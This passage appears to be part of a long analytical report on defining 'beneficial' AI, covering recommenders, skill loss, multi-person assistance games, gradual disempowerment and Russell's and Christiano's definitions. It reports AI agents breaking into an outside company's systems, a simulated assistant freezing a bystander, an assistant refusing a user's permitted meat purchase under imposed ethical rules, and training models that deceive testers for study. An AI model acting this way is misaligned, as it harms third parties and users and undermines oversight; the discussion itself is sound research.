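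To apply the test to the viewer, suppose that his considered goals are learning about the world and keeping up with friends:

| Evening | Learning | Friends |
|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 7 | 2 |
| Dinner with friends | 2 | 8 |
| Celebrity quarrels | 1 | 1 |

Documentaries and dinners are both in *M* because neither beats the other on both goals. Both beat quarrels, so a recommender that offers him quarrels and changes nothing else gives him a weak benefit at most, however much he comes to enjoy them. If the recommender found a documentary that scored 8 for learning and 2 for friends, the benefit would be meaningful.

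Now suppose that months of short clips leave him unable to follow an hour-long programme. His characteristics have changed, and documentaries have dropped out of *Q*. He can still have dinner with friends, which has a higher total score (10 against 9), so adding up the scores would show no loss. But dinner gives him only 2 for learning, down from the 7 he used to have, so the recommender fails the second condition. It would also fail if the site hid documentaries so well that he could no longer find them.

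The verdict therefore depends on what happened to his options, not on the rise from 6 to 9 in his everyday enjoyment. London and Heidari have a separate objection to such sites. They call it exploitation to steer a person's choices for someone else's gain without regard to that person's plans, even without lies or threats. They consider this worry justified for platforms that profit from users' attention even when that harms the users.

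This approach deals well with adapted preferences. The woman who never went to school lacks a basic capability whether or not she minds, so the test counts her situation as a deprivation. The test only requires that she be free to attend lessons, so she can still choose not to. This makes a list of basic capabilities less intrusive than a list of things everyone must have. But somebody still has to write the list and set the minimum levels, and Russell hoped to leave that kind of decision to each person.

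London and Heidari's account deals less well with the recommender if the viewer changes deeply enough, because they treat *v* as fixed and leave changes in it to later work. If the site alters only what the viewer feels like watching, his considered goals stay the same and the designers can use them to judge the site. But if he stops caring about learning altogether, they must again choose between an old scale and a new one.

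The distinction between *u* and *v* does help when people foresee their own lapses. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order a burger. London and Heidari would allow software that a person installs before a night out to stop himself sending messages while drunk, because he chose the restriction himself and it is limited in time and scope. Alice also chose her restriction, but it has no end date. The assistant could reasonably hold her to it for an evening, but after a year her new request might be a change of mind rather than a lapse.

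### Losing skill and control

A person may lose something by getting what she asks for, even if her tastes and goals stay the same. Russell worries that people could become "lotus eaters", growing feebler as machines take over running civilisation. E. M. Forster imagined such a future in his 1909 story *The Machine Stops*.

Russell doesn't regard this as a defect in his definition. If people prefer a future in which they stay capable, a machine that serves their preferences about the future should sometimes stand back and let them do the work. He expects the trouble to come from designers. Because effort is tiring, people may choose to build machines that help a little more than a beneficial machine would.

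Skill loss also causes a problem for this report's formula for benefit. Suppose a translator's work is worth 6 a day when she works alone and 9 with an AI assistant, a benefit of 3. After two years of correcting the assistant's drafts, she can manage only 4 alone. Her work with the assistant is still worth 9, so the formula now gives a benefit of 5. The measured benefit has risen only because she has become worse at translating alone.

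The remedy is to compare her with how she would have done if she had never used the assistant. On that baseline the benefit is still 3 on days when the assistant works, and −2 on days when it doesn't. If it works on a fraction *p* of days, she does better than her former self as long as

9*p* + 4(1 − *p*) > 6,

which means that *p* must be above 0.4. So losing a skill can be a good bargain when the machine is reliable, as many people have found with mental arithmetic. Nor does reluctance to give up a tool prove that a skill has gone, since the developers who refused to work without AI in METR's follow-up may simply have wanted to save time.

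However, the calculation leaves out control. A translator who has lost her skill is also worse at noticing the assistant's mistakes. Like the travel assistant that stopped asking error-prone passengers, a translation assistant would have reason to consult its user less as her judgement declined, which would give her less practice and make her judgement even worse. Each step could raise her average result according to the assistant's model, while removing the person best placed to notice if the model was wrong. London and Heidari add that dependence by itself makes faults more serious, because a fault that used to be a nuisance can do serious harm once somebody needs the system for things that matter to her.

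Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, conclude that designers should protect agency separately instead of relying on people's intentions to protect it. They define agency as people's power to control their present and future goals, which requires being able to predict the effects of their actions and to make changes in the world. They argue that intentions have causes, and that a capable machine will be one of them. A machine that aims only to fulfil people's intentions can therefore succeed by making those intentions simpler and narrower. People might not notice, because they can still feel in control after losing it.

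Mitelut and colleagues support this with simulations in which a machine recommends actions to a simple learning agent. The recommendations are truthful and involve no pressure, but the agent can still end up with fewer options. When the machine can also affect the agent's values, it changes them drastically, even though its influence is ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences on the agent. They suggest a hard limit on how much an AI system may influence values. The simulations show that small, repeated influences can add up, but we can infer little about the size of the effect in people, who get bored and have friends who argue with them.

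The claim that machines aligned with people's intentions will converge on reducing human agency is too strong. It resembles the result about real-time reward, which holds only if changing the person increases the machine's reward and the machine plans far enough ahead. If a machine's objective included the person's wish to stay in control, the machine would treat a loss of control as undesirable. The better argument for a separate safeguard is that this wish is easy to leave out of the objective. People seldom mention it when they ask for a translation, and a machine whose prior omits it will give it no weight.

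Mitelut and colleagues also want to rely more on AI systems to judge whether people are losing agency, because the effects may be too complex for people to foresee. This partly defeats the purpose, since people would then depend on machines to determine whether they were too dependent on machines. Some checks don't require AI. For example, the translator's employer could have her work alone for one day a month. Her output would drop by 3 if she had kept her skill and by 5 if she had fallen to 4, so they would both learn which had happened.

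## What if helping one person harms others?

A translator who gets more done with an AI assistant may take work from a translator without one. Russell's definition refers to people's objectives in the plural, but most of the mathematics so far includes only the user's gains and losses.

Suppose a manager's AI assistant reserves the only quiet meeting room for a week. This is worth 5 to the manager and −3 to each of two colleagues who need the room. The manager and her machine together gain 5, but the three people together lose 1. Having the assistant defer to the manager doesn't prevent this. If it asks first, she will say yes because she benefits, and an off switch protects only the person who controls it.

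The manager may care about her colleagues, and Russell would count that as one of her preferences. If each point they lose bothers her as much as losing *w* points herself, the booking is worth 5 − 6*w* to her. She will refuse it only if *w* is above 5/6, so she has to know about their losses and care about them almost as much as her own.

The total also depends on where the human-machine system ends:

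| People counted | Total |
|---|---|
| The manager | +5 |
| The manager and one colleague | +2 |
| The manager and both colleagues | −1 |
| All three, and a client who gains 2 from the meetings | +1 |

Counting more of the people affected changes the verdict twice, so there should be a reason for leaving anyone out. Those people may be far from the user. For example, METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents under test had broken into an outside company's systems.

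### Assistants that get in other people's way

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an assistant that serves one person while another shares the same space. A user and a bystander walk towards goals on a 5-by-5 grid, where boxes can block their way. The assistant moves the boxes, and its training rewards it only for helping the user.

The researchers measured the bystander's empowerment, which is how much her next three actions affect what happens. It is counted in bits of information. If she picks one of four moves at random and each leads to a different square, a single move has 2 bits of influence. If boxes block all four, it has none. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment in 100 random layouts for each kind of assistant:

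| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer and serve the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant in the right-hand column is closer to one in an assistance game, since it works out what the user wants. When it could freeze the bystander, it did so whenever she moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated her movements as noise. The other assistant already assumed that she would move at random, so it had less reason to stop her.

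These percentages compare the trained assistant with one that acted at random, not with having no assistant. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner and the trained assistant leaves her there. The study counts this as a loss because a random assistant would sometimes free her by accident. This is easier to excuse than the freezing, since she would have been just as stuck with no assistant.

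The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered her, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less.

### Adding up several people's payoffs

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, extended the assistance game to *N* people with different rewards, *R*₁ to *R*_N. The machine maximises some combination of them,

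*W*(*R*₁, …, *R*_N).

*W* might be the sum of the rewards, or the smallest of them, which favours whoever is worst off.

The economist John Harsanyi argued for adding up people's utilities. Suppose two colleagues can share a prize, worth 5 to each, or toss a coin for it, worth 10 to the winner and 0 to the loser. Each expects 5 either way, so neither has a preference. The sum is 10 either way, so a machine that adds utilities rates the options equally. A machine that looks only at the worst-off person scores sharing at 5 and the coin toss at 0, so it favors sharing, although neither colleague does. Harsanyi proved that if each person and the group all rank gambles by expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever everyone in it is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

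The assumption about the group is open to doubt. Giving the whole prize to one colleague has the same expected total utility as tossing a coin for it, but many people would think the coin toss fairer. A machine that only adds up utilities can't take this into account unless the people themselves care about fairness.

Adding up everyone's welfare also counts pleasure in other people's suffering. If a humiliating video lowers its victim's welfare by 10 and raises that of eleven onlookers by 1 each, the total is +1. Harsanyi avoided this by leaving out malicious preferences such as sadism and envy, which changes the total to −10. This rule would be hard to apply in a machine that learns from behaviour. A colleague who asks it to cancel a rival's booking may want the room or may want to spite the rival, and the request looks the same either way. Russell lists "the preferences of evil individuals"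 among the open problems, along with relative preferences, such as wanting a bigger house than the neighbours have. If two neighbours each want the bigger house, the machine can't satisfy both, and it isn't obvious whether their wish is envy or ordinary ambition.

Another difficulty is that the weights require a common scale. The numbers in a utility function describe one person's choices and would describe them equally well if they were all halved, so we can't tell from those choices which scale is right. If we halve the figures for the manager's colleagues, the room booking lowers each one's utility by 1.5, and the total becomes +2 instead of −1.

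In an earlier paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) deal with this by assuming that each person's utilities for all the options add up to 1. This gives everyone equal weight, but someone with a mild preference for one room then counts as much as someone who needs it for medical reasons. Measuring how much people would pay would instead favor rich people, who can offer more for something that matters less to them.

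### Reasons to exaggerate

With several people, an assistance game is no longer fully cooperative. Each person wants the machine to serve their own interests, so people may mislead it.

Suppose two housemates share a heating controller that sets the temperature to the average of what they choose on the dial. One wants 18° and the other wants 22°, so if both are honest they get 20°. But if the second turns the dial to 26°, the average is 22° and she gets exactly what she wants. In general, when *N* people share such a system, the most effective lie is

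*N* × (what she wants) − (the sum of everyone else's choices),

which here is 2 × 22 − 18 = 26. Fickinger and colleagues derive a version of this formula for a common method of learning from demonstrations, and show that a computer can find the best lie quickly. They compare it with the case of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Pranksters fed it extreme messages and had it making racist comments within a day.

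A better averaging rule can't solve the problem in general. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that if a deterministic procedure gives each person a strategy that is best whatever the others do, then either the procedure has at most two possible outcomes or one person decides the outcome. He later proved a similar result for procedures that involve chance.

Fickinger and colleagues discourage lying by having the machine learn from work that people do for themselves, so anyone who misrepresents her preferences gets a worse result from her own work. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to *M*, she loses at least 1 by lying while she is working and gains at most *M* afterwards. Honesty is therefore best if she cares more than *M* times as much about her own work as about the machine's. They call such a game sufficiently "collegial".

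Suppose each housemate has the house alone for some days and sets the dial, and then the controller takes over. As before, a day that is *d* degrees off a housemate's preferred temperature gives that housemate a loss of *d*². If the first housemate is honest and the dial moves in whole degrees, setting it to 23° raises the second housemate's loss by 1 on each of her own days and lowers it by 1.75 on each of the controller's days. She will be honest only if she has more than 1.75 days alone for each day the controller is in charge.

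The remedy therefore works best when people do most of the task themselves, which is when they need a machine least. A smaller personal stake still helps. Fickinger and colleagues calculated that, in a vote among three people with three options, giving voters a direct stake in their own choice cut the share of preferences open to manipulation from a third to a ninth.

### Many people with many machines

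Now suppose all three people in the office have an assistant. Each assistant books rooms in the way that suits its own user, which benefits that user by 5 and harms each of the others by 3. Everyone ends up with 5 − 3 − 3 = −1, which is worse than if nobody had an assistant. But anyone who gives up their assistant while the others keep theirs falls to −6. A proof that each machine benefits its user by 5, given what the others are doing, would therefore be correct, even though the three machines together make everyone worse off.

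In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger note that most technical work on catastrophic risks from AI had looked at one person delegating to one system. They don't expect that situation to last, because if a powerful system works for one person, other people will want a share in controlling it, its makers will want to sell copies, and rivals will try to build their own.

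Critch and Krueger give reasons for both optimism and pessimism about how people would cope. Governments agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. But competing trading programs helped cause the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Critch and Krueger don't predict which example AI will resemble, but they recommend preparing for the worse one before powerful systems are common. This is sensible, because in the office example, people would still need rules about bookings even if each user were served perfectly.

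They also explain why they worked on human survival rather than on provable benefit to all of humanity. They write that benefit is the more general problem because people's preferences are ill-defined, changeable and in conflict, whereas people might more easily agree on what counts as extinction.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well now partly because they need people to function. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income pays for labour. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems do this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments that keep people in these roles will lose to those that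 don't, and institutions will have less reason to look after people.

Using one institution to correct another may only move the problem. Suppose a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can then afford to live, but they depend on payments from a state that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens. They think the process could end in a permanent loss of human influence, and possibly extinction, even if each AI system follows its instructions.

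*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests an earlier stage in which people compete against teams of people and AI assistants. If such teams win because they are efficient, but their work reflects their members' values less well, important work could drift away from what people want even if every team includes a person.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough forum notes, objects that people would still own capital after their labour lost its value. AI systems could invest it for them, and governments could tax the machines' earnings. More likely, a few owners and officials would keep power and everyone else would lose it. The notes rate the disempowerment of all humans, with technical alignment solved, as about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

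In the discussion that follows, *Also very rough response* answers that property rights are only as secure as the state that enforces them. People who lose their savings can usually go back to work, but not if nobody needs their labour. The response also compares future leaders to the British king, because officials still collect taxes in his name but he doesn't control them. Another commenter pointed out that Charles I was beheaded, so the comparison suggests a violent takeover more than a gradual one.

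Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as organised opposition. People who expect to lose their influence may fight to keep it. This makes a smooth decline less likely, but the conflict could also do serious harm.

Much depends on whether people with good AI advisers could agree to stop. In *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, a defender of the original argument is uncertain whether such agreements get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together. AI diplomats might end an arms race, or they might find cleverer ways to threaten each other. Laws could also protect people, but *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that they will last only if the penalty for an AI that breaks them stays large relative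 to what the AI can produce.

The claim that everyone would lose power despite well-aligned machines is still speculative. There is a stronger case that most people could lose it, because wealth would probably become much more concentrated, even according to the sceptical notes. That possibility is enough to create a problem for a definition of benefit based on the user, since each machine could serve its owner perfectly while most people, who own no such machine, became worse off.

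### Who counts?

Helping a person can also harm animals. Russell's first principle refers to human preferences, so animals count only as much as people care about them. If a machine helps a farmer save money by crowding his hens, it considers their suffering only if that suffering bothers the farmer or somebody else.

Animals' preferences can be observed. A hen that pushes through a heavy door to reach a nest gives evidence of what she wants, much as a passenger does by looking at the clock. Designers could include her in the sum, but they would have to decide how much weight to give her, and comparing a person's preference scale with a hen's is even harder than comparing two people's.

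Including animals would also restrict what the machine does for its user. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) considers a personal assistant that won't let its user buy meat because of its ethical rules. The people who chose those rules are then responsible for subjecting her to standards she doesn't accept. Whether this amounts to coercion depends on the circumstances. The refusal matters little if she can walk to a butcher, but much more if every shop takes orders only through such assistants. But if animals count, letting her buy whatever she likes also imposes something on them.

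People who haven't been born yet raise a different difficulty, because they have no behaviour for a machine to learn from. They can influence it only through the preferences of people alive now, who may care about their grandchildren but much less about anyone later. The discount factor in an assistance game can further reduce the weight given to future interests. At 3% a year, a benefit of 100 a century from now counts as about 5. Discounting may accurately describe one person's impatience, but it is a poor reason to give someone else's life less weight.

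The machine's actions may also affect how many people there will be. Suppose one policy leads to 10 billion people with lives worth 8 each, and another to 100 billion with lives worth 1 each. The second has the higher total (100 billion against 80 billion), but the first has the higher average. When the population is fixed, totals and averages always rank policies the same way, so a machine could not learn which to use by observing how people treat their neighbours. Critch and Krueger mention a stranger case, in which only digital copies of human minds remain, and leave open whether humanity would then be extinct.

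### Misuse and adoption

In *If We Succeed*, Russell says that people might not be "home free" even if researchers solved all these problems and could build machines that were provably beneficial to everyone who counts. Governments and companies would still have to agree on how to design such machines, and somebody would have to stop people from using other designs.

He is fairly hopeful about agreement. An accident would damage a whole industry, not only the company that caused it, so companies have a reason to accept strict standards early. Mobile phone makers already require apps to pass automatic checks. But he warns that companies, elites or countries may try to keep general-purpose AI and its benefits for themselves, and a machine that serves only its owner would help them do so.

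Russell is less hopeful about enforcement. Someone who wanted to take over the world, whom he calls "the next Dr. Evil", could remove the safeguards, including Harsanyi's rule against malicious preferences, and use a badly designed system that ends up destroying the world. Russell compares the problem to malicious software, which people have never managed to contain. He mentions two novels, Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* and Frank Herbert's *Dune*, in which societies ban intelligent machines. He thinks a less drastic approach may be possible for AI if people first find institutions that can deal with malicious software.

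## Should AI be defined by its outcomes at all?

A law against the next Dr. Evil's machine has to apply to that machine. If "AI" meant only machines that benefit people, the law would miss it, because a system that ends up destroying the world benefits nobody. Russell did ask for a change in the definition of AI, so it matters what he was trying to define. A definition could settle any of three things:

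- which systems count as AI;
- what AI researchers should try to build;
- which systems deserve the word "beneficial".

People separate these questions when they talk about drugs. Thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women took in the late 1950s, caused severe birth defects, but it was still a drug, and drug laws covered it. Drug researchers try to find drugs that help people. Whether a particular drug helps patients with a particular illness is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

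Russell's wording mostly fits the second question. In 2017, he called for a change from a field concerned with pure intelligence, whatever the objective, to one concerned with provably beneficial systems. But in his 2022 essay, he wrote that a more sensible definition of AI "would have machines pursuing our objectives", which sounds like a definition of the machines. Some objections to his proposal succeed against only one of these readings.

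### Intelligence without benefit

One objection is that people can define AI without mentioning what it is good for. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Defining "Artificial Intelligence"*, suggests that something is an AI if it is both artificial and intelligent, where both words have vague boundaries. He prefers this definition because more precise ones cover too much or too little. If AI means intelligent machines, it may include people, since the human body is a machine in one standard sense. If it means intelligent digital computers, it leaves out analogue devices and systems that somebody might one day grow from living cells.

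Schwitzgebel also discusses a definition that writers often credit to Russell and Norvig's textbook, although he couldn't find the exact words in his copy. It describes AI as designing and building agents that perceive their surroundings and act on them, which makes AI an activity rather than a kind of thing. He objects that this seems to exclude systems that evolve by reproduction and selection, because nobody designs or builds those. None of the definitions he compares refers to benefit.

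Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical measure in 2007 that is just as neutral. They score an agent π by

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(μ, π),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more. An agent that expects 0.9 in an environment with a 3-bit program gains 0.9/8, or about 0.11, while the same success in one with a 10-bit program adds less than 0.001. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find *K* for every environment. The rewards could be for curing patients or for stealing passwords, and the formula is the same.

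In his 2022 essay, Russell rejected a single scale of machine intelligence. He wrote that a search engine remembers very well but can't plan, while a chess program plans very well but can't remember. That is a good reason to doubt that one number is enough, but separate scores for memory and planning wouldn't measure whether a machine is beneficial either. Russell also needs a 'notion of intelligence that doesn't imply benefit, because he warns that a highly competent machine with the wrong objective is more dangerous than an incompetent one.

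The objection therefore rules out benefit as a test of which systems count as AI. Using it that way would also have bad practical consequences. In a talk called *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) complained that while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, there were several attempts to define general-purpose AI systems as not AI systems at all, which would have left them completely unregulated. A test based on benefit would let anyone whose system did harm avoid regulation in the same way.

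Neutrality matters less when the question is what researchers should try to build, and nobody expects the word "beneficial" to be neutral. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called it the science and engineering of making intelligent machines. Engineers can reasonably aim only at machines that help people, but scientists also have to study machines that don't. Somebody who wants to know why a language model deceives its testers, for example, may have to train one that does. Russell could reply that such work serves the same aim indirectly, but his definition fits the engineering better than the science.

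### Bridges, reactors and aeroplanes

Russell replies to people who want a neutral field that other kinds of engineering include their purpose. He made the comparison in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment on the website Edge. In a passage quoted by the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, he proposed changing the field's goals so that alignment would be part of AI, as containment is part of fusion research.

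In his January 2017 slides, Russell asked whether the field of AI could change how it defines itself, and pointed out that a civil engineer says "I design bridges", not "I design bridges that don't fall down". By 2024, he was calling the phrase "making AI safe" a conceptual trap because it suggests that machines arrive finished, like an alien spaceship, and researchers then have to make them safe. He wanted AI to become less like avant-garde cookery and more like aviation and nuclear power.

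The bridge comparison supports a definition of the field's aim, but not of the machines. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in the wind in 1940, four months after it opened. It was still a bridge, despite being a very bad one, and engineers learned a lot from it. Similarly, an AI system that harms its users can fail by the field's standards and still be an AI system.

Comparing AI to fusion makes AI look better than it is. In a fusion reactor, fuel that touches the walls cools down and the reaction stops. A reactor that can't contain its fuel therefore produces no power, so researchers had to solve that problem to make progress. But the fission reactor at Chernobyl produced electricity without an adequate containment building until it exploded in 1986. AI systems are more like fission reactors in this respect, since a recommender can earn money for years while leaving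 its users worse off.

Russell's reply is partly economic. He wrote in 2017 that the household robot industry would be out of business if one badly designed robot cooked the family cat for dinner because it understood the cat's nutritional value but not its sentimental value. This is plausible for harm that customers can see, but much less so for a slow loss of skill that they don't notice, or for harm to somebody else. In those cases developers can succeed commercially without doing people any good, which is why Russell has to argue for the change, whereas nobody had to persuade fusion researchers to contain their fuel.

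A less dramatic question from the 2017 slides supports Russell's case better. He asked whether all mistakes in labelling photographs are equally bad. Suppose one program makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 photos, and one of them labels a person as an animal. Another makes 15, all of which confuse breeds of dog. If an ordinary mistake counts as 1 and the insulting one as 100, the first program's total is 109 and the second's is 15. An engineer who only counts errors would choose the first. So even for programs that nobody would call superintelligent, we can't properly judge which is better without asking what people care about.

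### Good motives and good results

Outcomes depend on what a machine is trying to do and how well it does it. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition that covers only the first. An AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. He called this property "intent alignment" in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). In his 2018 example, an assistant buys apples because it thinks its user likes them, but the user prefers oranges. Christiano counts this assistant as aligned because it was trying to do what the user wanted.

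To compare this with Russell's definition, suppose that some assistants try to buy the fruit a customer wants, while others buy whichever fruit pays them the higher commission. Either kind can have a good week or a bad one:

| | She gets oranges | She gets apples |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to buy what she wants | It knows that she prefers oranges | It thinks that she prefers apples |
| Trying to earn commission | Oranges pay more this week | Apples pay more this week |

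Suppose oranges are worth 5 to her and apples 1. If she shopped herself, she would get oranges but lose 1 for the trip, so the baseline without an assistant is 4 a week. Judged by one week, an assistant that seeks commissions and brings oranges is better than a well-meaning one that brings apples.

If she complains about the apples after the first week, the well-meaning assistant buys oranges from then on. Over ten weeks it provides 1 + 9 × 5 = 46, compared with 40 if she shopped for herself, so its benefit is +6. The commission-seeker ignores her complaint. If oranges pay a higher commission in half the weeks, it provides 5 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 30, a benefit of −10. The machine's motive was much better evidence than one week's result of what would happen when circumstances changed.

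A good motive is still neither necessary nor sufficient for benefit. A well-meaning assistant that can't tell apples from oranges will keep disappointing her. If oranges always paid the higher commission, the indifferent assistant would bring them every week, for a benefit of 10. She would, however, be relying on the shop never changing its prices.

Christiano accepted that an aligned machine can misunderstand instructions, miss a harmful side effect or even build an unaligned machine by mistake. He preferred the narrower definition because he thought that getting the motive right was more urgent than the other problems and would need different methods. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed in the discussion below the post. He wrote that an AI that is trying to help could certainly make mistakes, but that it seems much less likely to cause human extinction.

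Shah also defended working on the part of the problem that looks easier. Suppose someone has to say whether 21 tosses of a fair coin will give more heads or more tails, and can build one of two machines to report the tosses. The first is easy to build but misreports each toss 1% of the time. The second never errs, but there is only a 50% chance of finishing it in time. The first leads to the right answer about 97% of the time. The second does so only 75% of the time, since the person has to guess if it isn't ready. Shah meant the example only to show why an imperfect plan can be the better one, and its numbers don't estimate anything about AI.

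Others in the discussion doubted that motive and competence can be separated so neatly. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, asked about an algorithm that infers a person's preferences from their behaviour, makes a wrong assumption about how people behave, and ends up with an entirely wrong objective. It might be trying to do what the person wants and failing, or it might be optimising something else. Shah thought the algorithm, as Kosoy described it, wasn't aligned, though he admitted the case was fuzzy.

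This algorithm and the assistant that bought apples may differ in whether evidence can correct their mistakes. The heating controller's prior stopped at 22°, so it could never learn that its owner wanted 24°, however often she turned the dial. Its designer could make it look well-meaning by widening the prior, without changing anything that resembles a motive, so its failure to learn may not show that it wasn't really trying to find out. Christiano conceded in his post that it is unclear how to apply words such as "intention" to an AI. He also rejected the idea that a system is trying to do whatever its training rewarded. He pointed out that evolution selected people for having descendants, but most people aren't trying to do that.

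Wei Dai, a computer engineer, raised the case of a machine that imitates a well-meaning person and can consult a much more powerful machine. If the imitator carelessly asks a question that leads the second machine to do something terrible, it's hard to say whether motive or competence was at fault. Shah called this a failure of competence in the imitator, but leaned towards calling it a failure of motive in the two machines together. The answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the system, as it did when judging whether a system is beneficial.

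Dai also objected that if somebody is wrong about her own values, a machine that does what she wants could be aligned and still harmful. Christiano answered that he meant "want" in an idealised sense, so his definition doesn't avoid the dispute about how to measure benefit.

In the same discussion, Christiano said he would be happy for people to use "beneficial AI" for AI that has good consequences and "alignment" for the narrower problem of motives. This seems right, since the two definitions answer different questions. Russell's proposal uses both. He considers a machine beneficial if people can expect good results from it, while his first principle, that the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, is about what the machine is trying to do.

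All four assistants in the table count as AI, whatever their motives or results, but the distinction between motive and result matters when a field takes benefit as its aim. If good results are the only aim, making machines more capable counts as progress just as much as making them better disposed towards people. A laboratory could work only on capability and still claim, with some justification, to be working on beneficial AI. The aim therefore needs to include motives as well. A developer who wants to call a system beneficial in new conditions also needs evidence about why it did well in the old ones.

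Christiano also withdrew part of his argument. He told Dai that it was bad to use a definition to set research priorities implicitly, and that he shouldn't have given the urgency of some problems as a reason for his own definition. The same concern applies to redefining AI, but Russell says openly that his redefinition sets priorities and gives his reasons, so people who disagree know what they are disputing.

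### Luck, and whose expectation counts

Results also depend on luck, which is why Russell's definition refers to what people can expect. But it is unclear whose expectations count, since different people can expect different things from the same action.

Suppose an assistant advises a fruit grower whether to light heaters on cold nights. Lighting them costs 2, and a frost without them costs 10. One evening the assistant advises leaving them off. Whether that was good advice depends on whose probability of frost we use:

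| Whose probability | Chance of frost | Expected cost with heaters off | Cost with heaters on | Verdict on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's | 10% | 1 | 2 | Good |
| The grower's, from an old forecast | 25% | 2.5 | 2 | Bad |
| The weather service's, from the best data | 40% | 4 | 2 | Bad |
| Anyone's, after a night without frost | 0% | 0 | 2 | Good |

The word "expected" is meant to exclude the last row. If no frost comes, the grower saves 2, but the advice was still poor given the best evidence available.

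The assistant's own expectation can't be the standard either. A machine that chooses whatever it expects to be best will nearly always rate its own choices as beneficial, so by that standard even the heating controller with the broken sensor was beneficial. In his 2014 comment, as FHI quotes it, Russell described a decision's quality as its expected utility, with a utility function that a human designer presumably supplies. This adequately describes competence within the standard model, but it leaves out whether the designer or the machine has the facts right.

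Using the grower's expectation has the opposite fault. An assistant with better data than the grower would get no credit for good advice that he expected to be bad, though such advice is the main reason to have an assistant.

Russell's later definition refers to what "we" can expect. This is best read as what an independent assessor could expect from the evidence available when people decide whether to use the system. On this reading, the advice to leave the heaters off was bad. The verdict on a system also depends on when the assessor makes it. An assessor with little data might reasonably approve the assistant in October and reject it in January, just as a regulator can withdraw a drug without admitting that the original approval was careless.

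The grower gets the extra evidence quickly. If the assistant gives a 10% chance of frost on each of ten nights and frost comes on four or more of them, either its forecasts are wrong or an event with about a 1.3% chance has occurred. Other outcomes take much longer to appear. Asbestos protected very well against fire, but the diseases it causes usually appear decades after people breathe it in. Some harms, such as a permanent loss of control over machines, could happen only once, so nobody will ever have a record of how often they occur.

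Russell would deal with late outcomes by proving in advance that a system is safe. In his 2024 talk he said that researchers who do their job properly won't have to do any testing, because their systems will be safe by construction. This is too strong, because a proof can be wrong about the world in all the ways that the heating controller was. It also doesn't match his own model of good practice, since aircraft makers test their designs as well as analysing them very thoroughly.

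His other suggestion in the talk is easier to apply. He would set red lines against plainly unacceptable conduct, such as breaking into other computers. Regulators could define these lines clearly enough to detect violations automatically. He would also require a detector that nobody can remove and an off switch in case the system crosses a line. These rules are less ambitious than a definition of benefit, but regulators could enforce them from the start, because they concern what a machine does and an inspector doesn't have to wait for the consequences.

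Outcomes depend partly on luck and can take years to appear. This is another reason not to use them to decide which systems count as AI, because an inspector would have to wait years to find out whether the law applied. It is also a reason not to call a system "beneficial" based on its actual results alone. The word can still describe a system's expected results, provided that whoever uses it says whose expectation it is and what evidence supports it. Researchers can still aim for beneficial outcomes, since people regularly aim at uncertain and distant results.

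### Who awards the label?

A developer with a financial interest in the answer is a poor judge of whether its own system is beneficial. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and said its mission was to ensure that such systems benefit all of humanity. Anthropic says its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

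OpenAI's wording handles two of the three definitions well. It defines general intelligence neutrally, so a harmful system could qualify, and it presents benefit only as an aim. But the mission doesn't set a baseline or date for measuring benefit, or establish who would judge it. If a model helped most people a little and put some of them out of work, supporters and critics could both quote the charter without being clearly wrong. A reader could also easily mistake the company's statement of its hopes for a description of its products.

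The word "good" has the same problem. According to AI for Good, a United Nations programme, Russell told its 2020 summit that we don't know how to define "good" as a fixed objective for a machine. He accepted that AI was already helping with global problems, but his point was that a worthy purpose in a project's title doesn't give the machine a worthy objective.

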